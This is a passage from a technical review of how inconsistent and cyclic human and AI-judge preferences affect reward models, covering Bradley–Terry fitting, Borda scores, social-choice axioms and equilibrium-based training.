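In a separate experiment on reward models, Wu swapped randomly selected labels in about 160,000 existing comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The preferred response's average lead in score fell much faster. It halved with 16% of labels wrong for the smaller of two models and with 33% wrong for the larger one.

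Random swaps have this effect because they shrink a majority without reversing it. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% of the labels are swapped, A still wins 58% of the comparisons. A still scores higher, but its lead in log-odds falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss most of the damage. When 50% of the labels are swapped, the labels are random, and using the reward model to pick the best of many responses was no better than picking at random. The model's scores for the chosen responses still kept rising, and its scores tended to favour longer responses.

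These figures don't measure how choice blindness affects a real dataset. An annotation form normally records the choice before anyone asks for a justification, so an annotator's failure to notice a later swap wouldn't change the recorded label.

### Preferences made on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't record an existing preference. Some are non-attitudes, where the person has no view and answers because the form requires it. Others are constructed preferences, which people form from whatever comes to mind when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both from errors caused by the form and from genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable over time and across wordings.

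Ghafouri and colleagues take their examples from two datasets with rating scales that start at 0 or 1 and end at 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Of 44 cases where a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the shares don't show how common either type is among annotations in general.

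Wording also mattered. When the same person rated the harmfulness of two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the least consistent annotators raised the average harm rating and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Part of the effect might have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter would tend to keep the strictest annotators.

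One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is that variation is itself informative. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn from it. They agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, but reply that a noise model can't distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference or one whose answers depend on the wording or the order.

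Randomizing the order of responses can cancel an annotator's bias toward one position, but there is no equivalent correction for the wording of the form. An annotator who always picks the second response will choose A 75% of the time if A is second in 75% of comparisons, but 50% of the time if the order is random. Someone with no preference who picks at random also chooses A 50% of the time, which wastes money but doesn't favour either response. Now suppose an annotator always chooses A when the form mentions accuracy first, and chooses A half the time when it mentions tone first. If both forms are equally common, A wins 75% of the time. If only a tenth of the forms mention accuracy first, A wins 55% of the time. The strength of this apparent preference for A depends on both the annotator and how often the company uses each form.

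### A separate score for each context

A natural remedy is to fit a separate score for each context. The annotator who ranks A, B, C on one form and C, B, A on the other then needs two scores, and each fits perfectly. This also works for Jane, whose restaurant choices formed a cycle until we accounted for where she started each evening.

But treating the same option as a different outcome when the alternative changes can remove any cycle of preferences. The philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice could reply that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly, so it is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have visited Rome. If the two count as different outcomes, his ranking is consistent. From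 best to worst, it is home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

Anyone can do the same with a cycle of AI responses:

| Observed choice | The same choice with contexts split |
|---|---|
| A over B | "A beside B" over "B beside A" |
| B over C | "B beside C" over "C beside B" |
| C over A | "C beside A" over "A beside C" |

The three responses are now six items, and each appears in only one comparison, so no cycle can form. If we may always divide the options further, transitivity no longer rules anything out, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

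*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that standard decision theory takes the description of the options as given and assumes it already includes everything relevant to the person. We therefore can't use the theory to determine which descriptions are legitimate. That seems right, but it means researchers who claim that preferences are transitive have to defend their own list of contexts.

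#### Limits that keep the claim testable

Researchers should fix the list of contexts in advance and define each one by something they can observe without looking at the choice. "Starting from the library" is an acceptable context for Jane because a researcher can record her location before she picks a restaurant. "In the mood for pizza" is not acceptable if the only evidence of her mood is that she chose pizza.

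Each context must also allow all three comparisons in a triple. Jane's friend can offer her all three pairs of restaurants on evenings when she starts from the library, and if her choices reliably formed a cycle, that would show her preferences aren't transitive in that context. The context "beside B" fails this requirement because it rules out comparing A with C. Finally, the contexts should predict new choices. If researchers split the data by wording because the split removed a cycle, the same difference between wordings should appear with new annotators.

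Another approach is to limit how much a response's score can depend on the other responses. Zhang and colleagues start with a formula that gives each response a separate score for every set in which it appears. This formula can fit any choice data, because each score can be set to the logarithm of the observed probability. A developer can then limit how the responses affect each other's scores, for example by letting each other response raise or lower a response's score by a fixed amount, regardless of what else is in the set.

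Five responses form 26 sets of two or more, with 49 independent choice probabilities in total. A model with one score per response has 4 free numbers, the capped version has 19, and the unlimited version has 49. So the capped version can still be wrong about larger sets. But it can match any win rates in pairs, including a perfect cycle, by adding half of the observed log-odds of A over B to A's score when the two appear together and subtracting half from B's. Ordinary comparison data covers only pairs, so it cannot refute even the capped version.

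A developer also needs contexts that still exist when people use the AI model. Users usually see one response at a time, so a score for response A when it is shown beside response B would be of little use. A request for a short answer is still present during use because it is part of the prompt, which the reward model already takes as input. Scores can therefore change with the prompt, but a cycle among responses to the same prompt, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, would still be inconsistent with a single reward score.

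## Cycle rates in preference data about AI outputs

The most detailed count of cycles in people's judgements of AI outputs comes from graphic design. For *TASTE*, published in May 2026, ten professional designers compared posters, logos, flyers and similar work by four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite). Five judged style on five criteria, and the other five judged how well the images followed a written description, on four criteria. Each criterion had its own set of 80 prompts. The designers saw two images at a time, without the generators' names, and had to pick one.

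A prompt counts as cyclic here if the majority preferences of its five designers form a cycle among any of the four images. The table also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two people's rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Judgements | Majority cycle | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Style: overall preference | 15.0% | 0.16 |
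| Style: mood and tone | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Style: visual hierarchy | 8.8% | 0.13 |
| Style: colour harmony | 13.8% | 0.10 |
| Style: typography | 7.5% | 0.12 |
| Description: overall preference | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Description: colour accuracy | 11.3% | 0.14 |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 15.0% | 0.18 |
| Description: typography | 6.3% | 0.22 |
| *Sushi* | 10.7% | 0.14 |
| *Films* | 14.6% | 0.22 |
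| *Photo-style AI images* | 6.0% | 0.30 |
| *Random rankings* | 21.1% | 0 |

Across all nine criteria, 84 of the 720 prompts (11.7%) have a cycle, whereas random rankings would have produced about 152. The total is far below the random rate, but only four of the criteria are significantly below it on their own. The differences between criteria are no larger than chance would produce with 80 prompts each, so there is little reason to think that spatial accuracy causes more cycles than typography.

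The three comparison rates come from larger datasets of rankings or ratings. For each sample, the researchers drew four items and five people at random, to match the shape of their own data. The film figure is the least certain because people had rated the films from 1 to 5, so many films must have tied, and breaking those ties to get a strict ranking could add cycles. The photo-style images come from the test portion of HPSv2, and the researchers kept only those from the four strongest generators. Including weak generators would probably have lowered the rate further, since nearly everyone would have ranked their images last.

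### What five votes can show

None of the 84 cycles is good evidence that designers in general have cyclic majorities. A designer with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a three-way cycle, so five such designers supply at most ten votes. Each step needs at least three votes for a majority, so at least two of the majorities must be 3–2, and the third can be no larger than 4–1.

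A 3–2 split is very weak evidence of what a wider population prefers. If 60% of all designers prefer one image and five of them split 3–2, the majority of the five will favour the other image 40% of the time. In *TASTE*, 46.6% of pairs split 3–2, compared with 62.5% for random rankings.

Even a cycle rate of 21%, the rate expected from random choices, wouldn't show that a single score fails, because if people split evenly on every pair, giving every output the same score represents their preferences perfectly.

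Small panels can also hide cycles. If a population consisted of three equal groups with the rankings of the Condorcet paradox, its majorities would be cyclic, but a random panel of five would show the cycle only 37% of the time. In the other cases, at least three of the five would come from the same group.

### Could a designer have given circular answers?

None of the 14,400 triples in individual designers' released comparisons is circular, though even rare slips would produce some circular triples. This is more surprising given how quickly the designers worked. Those in the style group ranked images for 400 prompts in about 16 hours. With six comparisons per prompt, they had about 24 seconds for each comparison, including the time spent reading the prompts.

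*TASTE* leaves unclear whether its software skipped comparisons that could have completed a cycle. It reports that each designer made all six comparisons for a prompt, but also that designers stopped once their ranking was settled. Five well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank four images, so designers may have stopped before making all six.

*TASTE* fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each designer's six judgements to get a strict ranking of the four images. With one comparison per pair, this model orders the images by their number of wins. Any circular triple among four images leaves at least two of them with the same number of wins, so a strict ranking would have needed a tie-break. *TASTE* doesn't mention one, which suggests that there were no individual cycles. We would expect this if the designers were perfectly consistent, but also if the software had filled in some of the answers.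 A log of the pairs that each designer actually saw would distinguish the two explanations. Without one, the absence of individual cycles is weak evidence that the designers were consistent.

### Few cycles don't rule out factions

*TASTE* argues that the low rates of majority cycles rule out groups of designers with incompatible tastes, because such groups would push the rate above 21%. It concludes that designers share one weak ranking, with individual noise, and that developers should therefore train one pooled model instead of separate models for different tastes.

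But two factions produce no cycles. When five designers split into two factions, one has at least three members. If those members rank the images the same way, they decide every pair, so the majority preference is their ranking, even if the other faction ranks the images in the opposite order.

More factions don't necessarily raise the cycle rate above the random rate either. Suppose the five designers split into factions of two, two and one, and each faction has its own random ranking. Any two factions form a majority, so the panel behaves like three independent voters. A given triple is cyclic 5.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for five independent voters. Factions produce many cycles only if their rankings resemble those in the Condorcet paradox.

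The agreement figures are better evidence against exactly opposed factions. If three designers shared one ranking and two held its reverse, the average τ would be −0.2, but every criterion has a positive average. Factions with unrelated tastes are harder to exclude. If the two rankings were uncorrelated, the average τ would be 0.4, and moderate noise would lower it to the observed 0.10–0.22.

A more direct test for factions is whether the same designers agree with each other across prompts. In the style group, one designer was part of the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria, and the description group had a similar outlier on three of four. That looks more like one unusual person than two camps, but in a group of only five, an outlier could also be the only representative of a sizeable minority. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) collected 12,000 comparisons of user-interface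 designs from 20 designers because pooled data can represent individual tastes poorly. Factions would be easier to detect in a larger panel like that than from the cycle rate of a panel of five.

### The missing figure for text

No comparable cycle rate seems to exist for people's judgements of AI-written text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. As described earlier, the largest text datasets have only two responses to compare, infer preferences from votes, or collect rankings and ratings that can't contain an individual cycle. SummEval, a standard dataset of machine-written summaries, has 16 summaries of each article, which would be ideal for counting cycles, but its three annotators rated the summaries from 1 to 5 instead of comparing them in pairs.

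Some human data on other subjects do suggest factions. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) analysed choices from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. A mixture of three rankings fit the choices best. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and other high-status people at the expense of children and pregnant women. The choices concern moral dilemmas, not AI outputs, and because they are pooled, they don't show whether each ranking belongs to a separate group of people. But they are a reason not to assume that people normally share one ranking, with some noise.

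### Cycle rates of AI judges

Much more is known about AI judges, models that compare responses in place of people. They supply many of the labels used in training. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of pairwise judging as now a core part of aligning leading models such as Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3. Researchers can also ask an AI judge about every pair, as often as necessary, at little cost.

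The reported rates look very different from one another, partly because they count different things. Jahan and colleagues report violation rates on long-form answers of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. If these rates leave out the triples in which B wins or loses both of its comparisons, the same judges have cycles in only about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. (This assumes that the labels A, B and C are arbitrary, so that B is the middle answer in a third of the transitive triples.)

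In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four AI judges compare every pair among eight summaries of each of 30 articles. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, but 33% to 50% of articles had at least one circular triple. On fluency, the share of articles was as high as 67% for one judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a cycle in 5.0% of sets of four responses for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

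Comparing each figure with what coin flips would produce makes them easier to read:

| Judge and material | What is counted | Rate | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5: long answers | Triples that could be circular | 4.7–15.3% | 50% |
| Four judges: coherence of summaries | All triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| The same judges and summaries | Articles with any circular triple | 33–50% | Over 99.9% |
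| GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2: sets of four | Sets with any cycle | 5.0–8.2% | 62.5% |

Gupta and Kumar treat the share of affected articles as a sign of inconsistency that the low average hides. For Llama-3.1-70B, their most consistent judge on coherence, that share mostly follows from the average rate and the number of triples per article. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if 0.8% of triples were circular and scattered at random, about 36% of articles would contain at least one. The actual figure was 33%. Mistral Small's circular triples were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, random scattering would put at least one in about 90% of articles, but only half had any, and in the worst article 30% of the triples were circular. Some clustering is natural even when mistakes are isolated, because one reversed comparison among eight summaries can create up to six circular triples. Still, a developer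 could use these concentrations to find articles that need a human judge.

These rates measure how often an AI judge contradicts itself, which isn't the same as having cyclic preferences. Liu, Zhang and colleagues interpret the cycles as random errors, but this is an assumption of their noise model. To test it, they would need to check whether cycles disappear or change direction when the judge compares the same pairs again.

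### Baselines and position bias

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined a popular use of AI judges, the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval. It ranks AI models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. This saves many comparisons, but it relies on the ranking being the same whichever baseline is chosen.

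The first test used four groups of three models and checked each instruction for a cycle among the three answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared in 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength and 8.5% when all three were close. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every group, not far from what random choices would produce.

Much of this cycling came from position bias. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs when the answers swapped places. Position bias can't explain all the cycles, though, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on instructions where swapping never changed its preference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

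When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of 20 models over all instructions, the cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) disappeared. But the rankings still depended on the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank under all 20 possible baselines.

Model rankings can change with the baseline even without a majority cycle, because the win rates don't have to fit a single score. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with one another, which would give them equal Bradley–Terry scores. Yet with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher, winning 72% of the time compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Some of the changes in rank are probably due to small errors in the win rates, which can make models of nearly equal strength swap places.

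Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results removes the dependence on one baseline. It also slightly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### One noisy ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues propose a different explanation for AI cycles. A model learns from text by millions of people with different values, so its choices may come from several rankings, each internally consistent. They asked seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) to compare all pairs of 50 items in four subjects: jokes, people in Moral Machine dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording and showed every pair in both orders.

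Chawla and colleagues first test for violations of strong stochastic transitivity that are too large to be sampling noise. They found them for every model and subject, even when the wording and order stayed the same. They conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices, but this is too strong because their test covers only noise that is equally large for every item and independent between items. If some pairs are harder to compare than others, choices based on a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as the laptop example showed.

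They then fitted a mixture of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores to each model's choices and tested it on held-out pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. So the inconsistencies contain a pattern that a single score misses. This doesn't show that the pattern comes from several rankings, because a mixture can also reproduce choices between options that are hard to compare.

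The number of rankings needed varied a lot. For the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five equally weighted rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Gemma 4 31B still failed the first test, which suggests that something other than multiple rankings caused the failure.

The factual questions are also a problem for the idea that the rankings represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A city has only one population, so this disagreement between rankings is confusion, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. A mixture of rankings in a model's choices could therefore reflect several systems of values, several mistaken beliefs, or both.

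### Do cycles fall as models improve?

More capable models generally have fewer cycles in their preferences. GPT-4-Turbo had far fewer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that intransitivity is common but worse in weaker judges. In the widest comparison, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between pairs of tasks and then started on the one they chose. The more capable models had fewer cycles, but a model could be consistent in choosing tasks without being consistent in judging other models' answers.

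Among models of similar ability, the relationship is much weaker. Jahan and colleagues' three judges all agreed with human preferences 68–69% of the time, but Gemini-2.5's violation rate was more than three times GPT-4o's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that more accurate judges don't always have lower cycle rates. The judges in these studies are older than today's leading models, which may have lower rates.

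A lower cycle rate doesn't by itself make a judge's labels more trustworthy. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge that draws a new random ranking for each run. It never produces a cycle within a run, but its rankings are unrelated between runs. The researchers found a milder version of this trade-off when three models ranked emergency patients and people who needed housing. Llama's comparisons contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

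Position bias can distort the cycle count in either direction. A judge that always picked the first response would look transitive if the software always listed the responses in the same order. If the software shuffled the order for each pair, the same judge would have cycles in a quarter of all triples. Some real judges are nearly this biased. *TASTE* had six AI models judge the designers' images, and one of them, Kimi-VL, chose the same position on 87% of pairs after the images were swapped. None of the six agreed with the designers' majority on more than 54% of pairs, when guessing would have given 50%.

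## What a single score does with inconsistent data

A reward model trained on circular preferences still gives every response a score, and for three responses we can calculate those scores exactly.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

In the Condorcet paradox, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal.

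If the dataset has no comparisons of C with A, the best fit puts A ahead of B by log 2, or 0.69, and B ahead of C by the same amount. These scores match the remaining data perfectly, but they also predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the order is B, C, A. If it is B and C, the order is C, A, B. Which response ranks first therefore depends on which pair is missing.

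Uneven sampling has a similar effect even when no pair is missing:

| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Half as many | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Equally many | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as many | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

The last row is the oddest because its order, C, B, A, contradicts two of the three majorities, although some orders contradict only one. The extra comparisons give C more wins and A more losses, which raises C's score and lowers A's, leaving B in between.

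Training can enlarge these small leads. If the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the reference model writes all three responses equally often, a model trained with the scores in the second row writes A 82% of the time.

### Why the fitted order follows the Borda score

At the best fit, the Bradley–Terry model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as that response had in the data. If we raise one response's score slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to that response's predicted wins minus its actual wins. This difference must be zero at the best fit, because otherwise a small change in the score would lower the penalty.

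When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a response's total wins are proportional to its Borda score, which is its average win rate. Suppose the fit scores A above B. The formula gives A a better chance than B against every other response, and a better than even chance of beating B. So A has more predicted wins than B. Since each response's predicted and actual win totals are equal, A also has the higher Borda score.

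Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, credit this result to earlier work by Anand Siththaranjan and coauthors. The argument applies even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. With uneven sampling, the fit still matches total wins, but those totals then depend partly on which other responses each one was compared with.

### A coherent majority is not enough

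A fitted score can also get the majority order wrong when there is no cycle. Suppose 55% of people rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C with 55%, and everybody prefers B to C, so the majority order is A, B, C, which a single score could match. But A's Borda score is 0.55 and B's is 0.725, so the fit puts B first, with scores of 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C.

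| Pair | Actual win rate | Rate the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |

If a share p of people has the first ranking, A's Borda score is p and B's is 1 − p/2. The fit therefore puts A first only when p is more than two thirds. In the 55% case, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes each response equally often, the AI model trained on the scores would write B more than 99% of the time.

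*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this kind of reversal in a small language model. The researchers simulated people choosing a favourite colour. 40% ranked red first, green second and blue last, and 60% ranked blue first, red second and green last. Standard training produced a model that nearly always answered "red", although most people put blue first. When the researchers removed green from the options, the same method produced a model that answered "blue".

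Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. In the 55:45 example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. A developer who wants a response that few people dislike might reasonably choose B. The result is an error only if the score is meant to follow the majority in each pair.

#### A winner above a cycle

The fit can also find the majority's favourite when there is a cycle. In the four-response example from Liu and colleagues, the win rates are:

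| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | – | 51% | 46% | 47% | 0.480 |
| Response 2 | 49% | – | 51% | 48% | 0.493 |
| Response 3 | 54% | 49% | – | 49% | 0.507 |
| Response 4 | 53% | 52% | 51% | – | 0.520 |

Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, and response 4 beats all three, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Response 4 also has the highest Borda score, so the fit ranks it first. The fit ranks the other three in the order 3, 2, 1, which contradicts two of the three majorities in the cycle.

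The 55:45 example shows that the fit doesn't always rank a Condorcet winner first, but it can never rank one last. A Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons with every rival, so its Borda score is above 0.5, which is the average for all responses.

### What fitted scores guarantee

Researchers in social choice, the study of how groups combine preferences, judge a method by conditions it should always meet. One is Pareto optimality, also one of Arrow's conditions, which requires A to score higher than B if everybody prefers A. Another is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority preferences between pairs if those preferences form a ranking. The usual fit violates this condition in the 55:45 example.

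Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that it can break both. They assume that every annotator ranks all the responses and that every pair counts equally, so the failures don't come from missing data. They also make a more restrictive assumption, that the score and each annotator's ranking both come from weighted sums of the same fixed features. Their version of pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majority ranking only when some weighted sum could produce it.

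A version of their example uses two features, detail and warmth. Response A has 2 points for detail and 1 for warmth, B has 1 for each, and C has none. Each response also has a near-copy with very slightly less detail, and the near-copy of C is also very slightly warmer. Sixty percent of the annotators like both features, but like warmth twice as much as detail. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

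Everybody prefers the near-copy of C to C, one group because it is warmer and the other because it is less detailed. But the fit has only two weights, and the larger differences between A, B and C determine them. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 60% of the time, so the best fit spaces their scores evenly. A and B differ only in detail, while B and C differ in both detail and warmth, so even spacing requires a weight of about 0.27 for detail and almost none for warmth. The near-copy then scores lower than C because it is slightly less detailed and its extra warmth adds almost nothing to its score.

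The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry penalty and a broad class of similar ones, so switching to another standard penalty doesn't help. But a large reward model learns its features as well as their weights, so it could learn to separate C from its near-copy if the data covered them. The result is more worrying for responses that weren't in the training data, because the model must score those with the features it already has.

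#### Majority labels and single labels

Ge and colleagues also consider replacing all the labels for a pair with one label for the majority's choice. This restores pairwise majority consistency, even with fixed features, but not Pareto optimality. They prove that no method can restore Pareto optimality if it uses fixed features and only which response the majority prefers in each pair. They propose a rule that meets both conditions. It ranks responses by how many others each one beats, as far as the features allow, and never overrules a unanimous preference.

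Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it breaks such basic conditions. They drop the restriction to fixed features, so each response can have any score. They then assume that each pair of responses is judged by exactly one annotator. Every recorded win rate is therefore 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of other responses it beats. Only a Condorcet winner can beat all the others, so if there is one, the fit puts it first. If the labels form a ranking, the fit recovers the whole ranking.

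| Scores | Labels | Always follow unanimous preferences? | Always follow a majority ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of fixed features | Every annotator's | No | No |
| Weighted sum of fixed features | One majority label per pair | No | Yes, if the features allow it |
| Free | Every annotator's, equally many per pair | Yes | No |
| Free | One annotator per pair | No | Yes, as recorded |
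| Free | One majority label per pair | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row fails on unanimity because the scores tie when the three labels for A, B and C form a cycle, even though the only annotator who compared A with B preferred A.

The phrase "as recorded" seriously limits that row, because the "majority" in each pair is a single person. Suppose we draw a random annotator for each pair in the 55:45 example. A beats both rivals in the recorded labels only 30% of the time, B does so 45% of the time, and the labels contain a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the fit finds the winner in the labels, but that winner is more likely to be B than A, even though most people prefer A. The theorem therefore explains less about the success of RLHF than it first appears to.

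The assumption also does not fit common practice well. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's procedure, in which an annotator ranks four to nine responses. If one person ranks all of them, the fit reproduces that person's ranking.

Majority labels avoid the problem if many people judge each pair, but they discard the size of each majority. When the labels form a complete ranking, widening every gap between scores always lowers the penalty a little more, so no finite scores fit best. The size of the gaps then depends on when the developer stops training or on other limits in the software, which is a problem for training with a penalty.

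### Modelling pairs instead of responses

A developer can avoid scores altogether by training a pairwise preference model, which reads two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each response its own score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks. Comparing every pair of ten responses takes 45 predictions, while scoring them takes ten. The prediction also depends on which response the model reads first, even when the developer shuffles the order during training.

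Their own model gives each response a short list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. The log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If the arrows for A, B and C have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, the angles from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so the model predicts that 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. It processes each response only once and has no position bias. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the arrows' tips lie on a straight line.

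A flat surface can't represent every preference. For one response to beat three others, their arrows must all lie within the same half-turn from its own, and three arrows within a half-turn can't form a cycle. The four responses in Liu and colleagues' example therefore need more dimensions. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes adding an ordinary score to the arrows:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + a cyclic term from the arrows

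A response with a high enough score can then beat everything in a cycle, regardless of the arrows. The two terms are meant to correspond to the score and cyclic parts of the Hodge decomposition, but here a neural network has to learn them from examples.

### Training without a best response

A model that predicts which of two responses people prefer doesn't determine which response an AI model should write. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, addresses this by making training a game between two copies of the AI model. Each copy is trained to write responses that people would prefer to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither copy can improve its chances of being preferred by changing how often it writes each response.

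We can solve the game for a three-response cycle. Suppose A beats B with a share of 50% + x, B beats C with 50% + y, and C beats A with 50% + z. The opponent writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. At equilibrium every response must win exactly half the time against this mixture, since the other copy would otherwise switch to one that did better. This requires

xb = zc, yc = xa, za = yb

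The solution is a : b : c = y : z : x, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If all three margins are equal, the AI model writes each response a third of the time.

If the majorities are unequal, with 90% of people preferring A to B, 60% preferring B to C and 60% preferring C to A, the equilibrium is to write C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A first, because A has the highest average win rate, 65%. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three equally often, a model trained on the fitted scores would write A more than 98% of the time, although 60% of people prefer C to A. At the equilibrium, no single response is preferred to the model's output more than half the time.

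Social choice theorists had already described the same solution as a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other random choice beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the two are the same if ties count as half a win for each side. They tested this with their simulated colours, using 2,048 comparisons drawn from the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox. A model trained with this kind of method named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained on a reward score always answered "green".

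Green had no real advantage. With about 680 comparisons per pair, chance typically separates two of the fitted scores by about 0.06. If the penalty is very weak, with β = 0.01, a lead of 0.06 makes the AI model about 400 times as likely to write the higher-scoring response as the other. A stronger penalty would have kept the answers more varied, but also closer to what the model wrote before training.

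Equilibrium training doesn't always produce varied responses. Liu and colleagues prove that if there are no ties and one response beats every other head-to-head (a Condorcet winner), the only equilibrium is to write that response every time. In their four-response example, the model would always write response 4, even though it is preferred to each of its rivals only 51% to 53% of the time. Even without a Condorcet winner, some responses in a cycle may have zero probability at equilibrium.

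Xiao and colleagues argue that an AI model should preserve such disagreement. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, the model should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. They show that, with more than two responses, a model can match the split for every pair only if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly. In that case, standard training produces the matching proportions when β is 1 and the reference model gives every response equal probability. A single score can therefore preserve minority preferences that equilibrium training would remove.

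### Do the measured gains come from cycles?

Models that can represent cycles usually do better on benchmarks than models with one score. The table below shows the percentage of test cases each type got right, using the best number of dimensions for each base model. The model must pick the better of two responses in RewardBench, and the best of four in most of RewardBench 2.

| Test and source | Base model | Score only | Arrows only | Score and arrows |
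|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | Gemma 2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | Llama 8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | Llama 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

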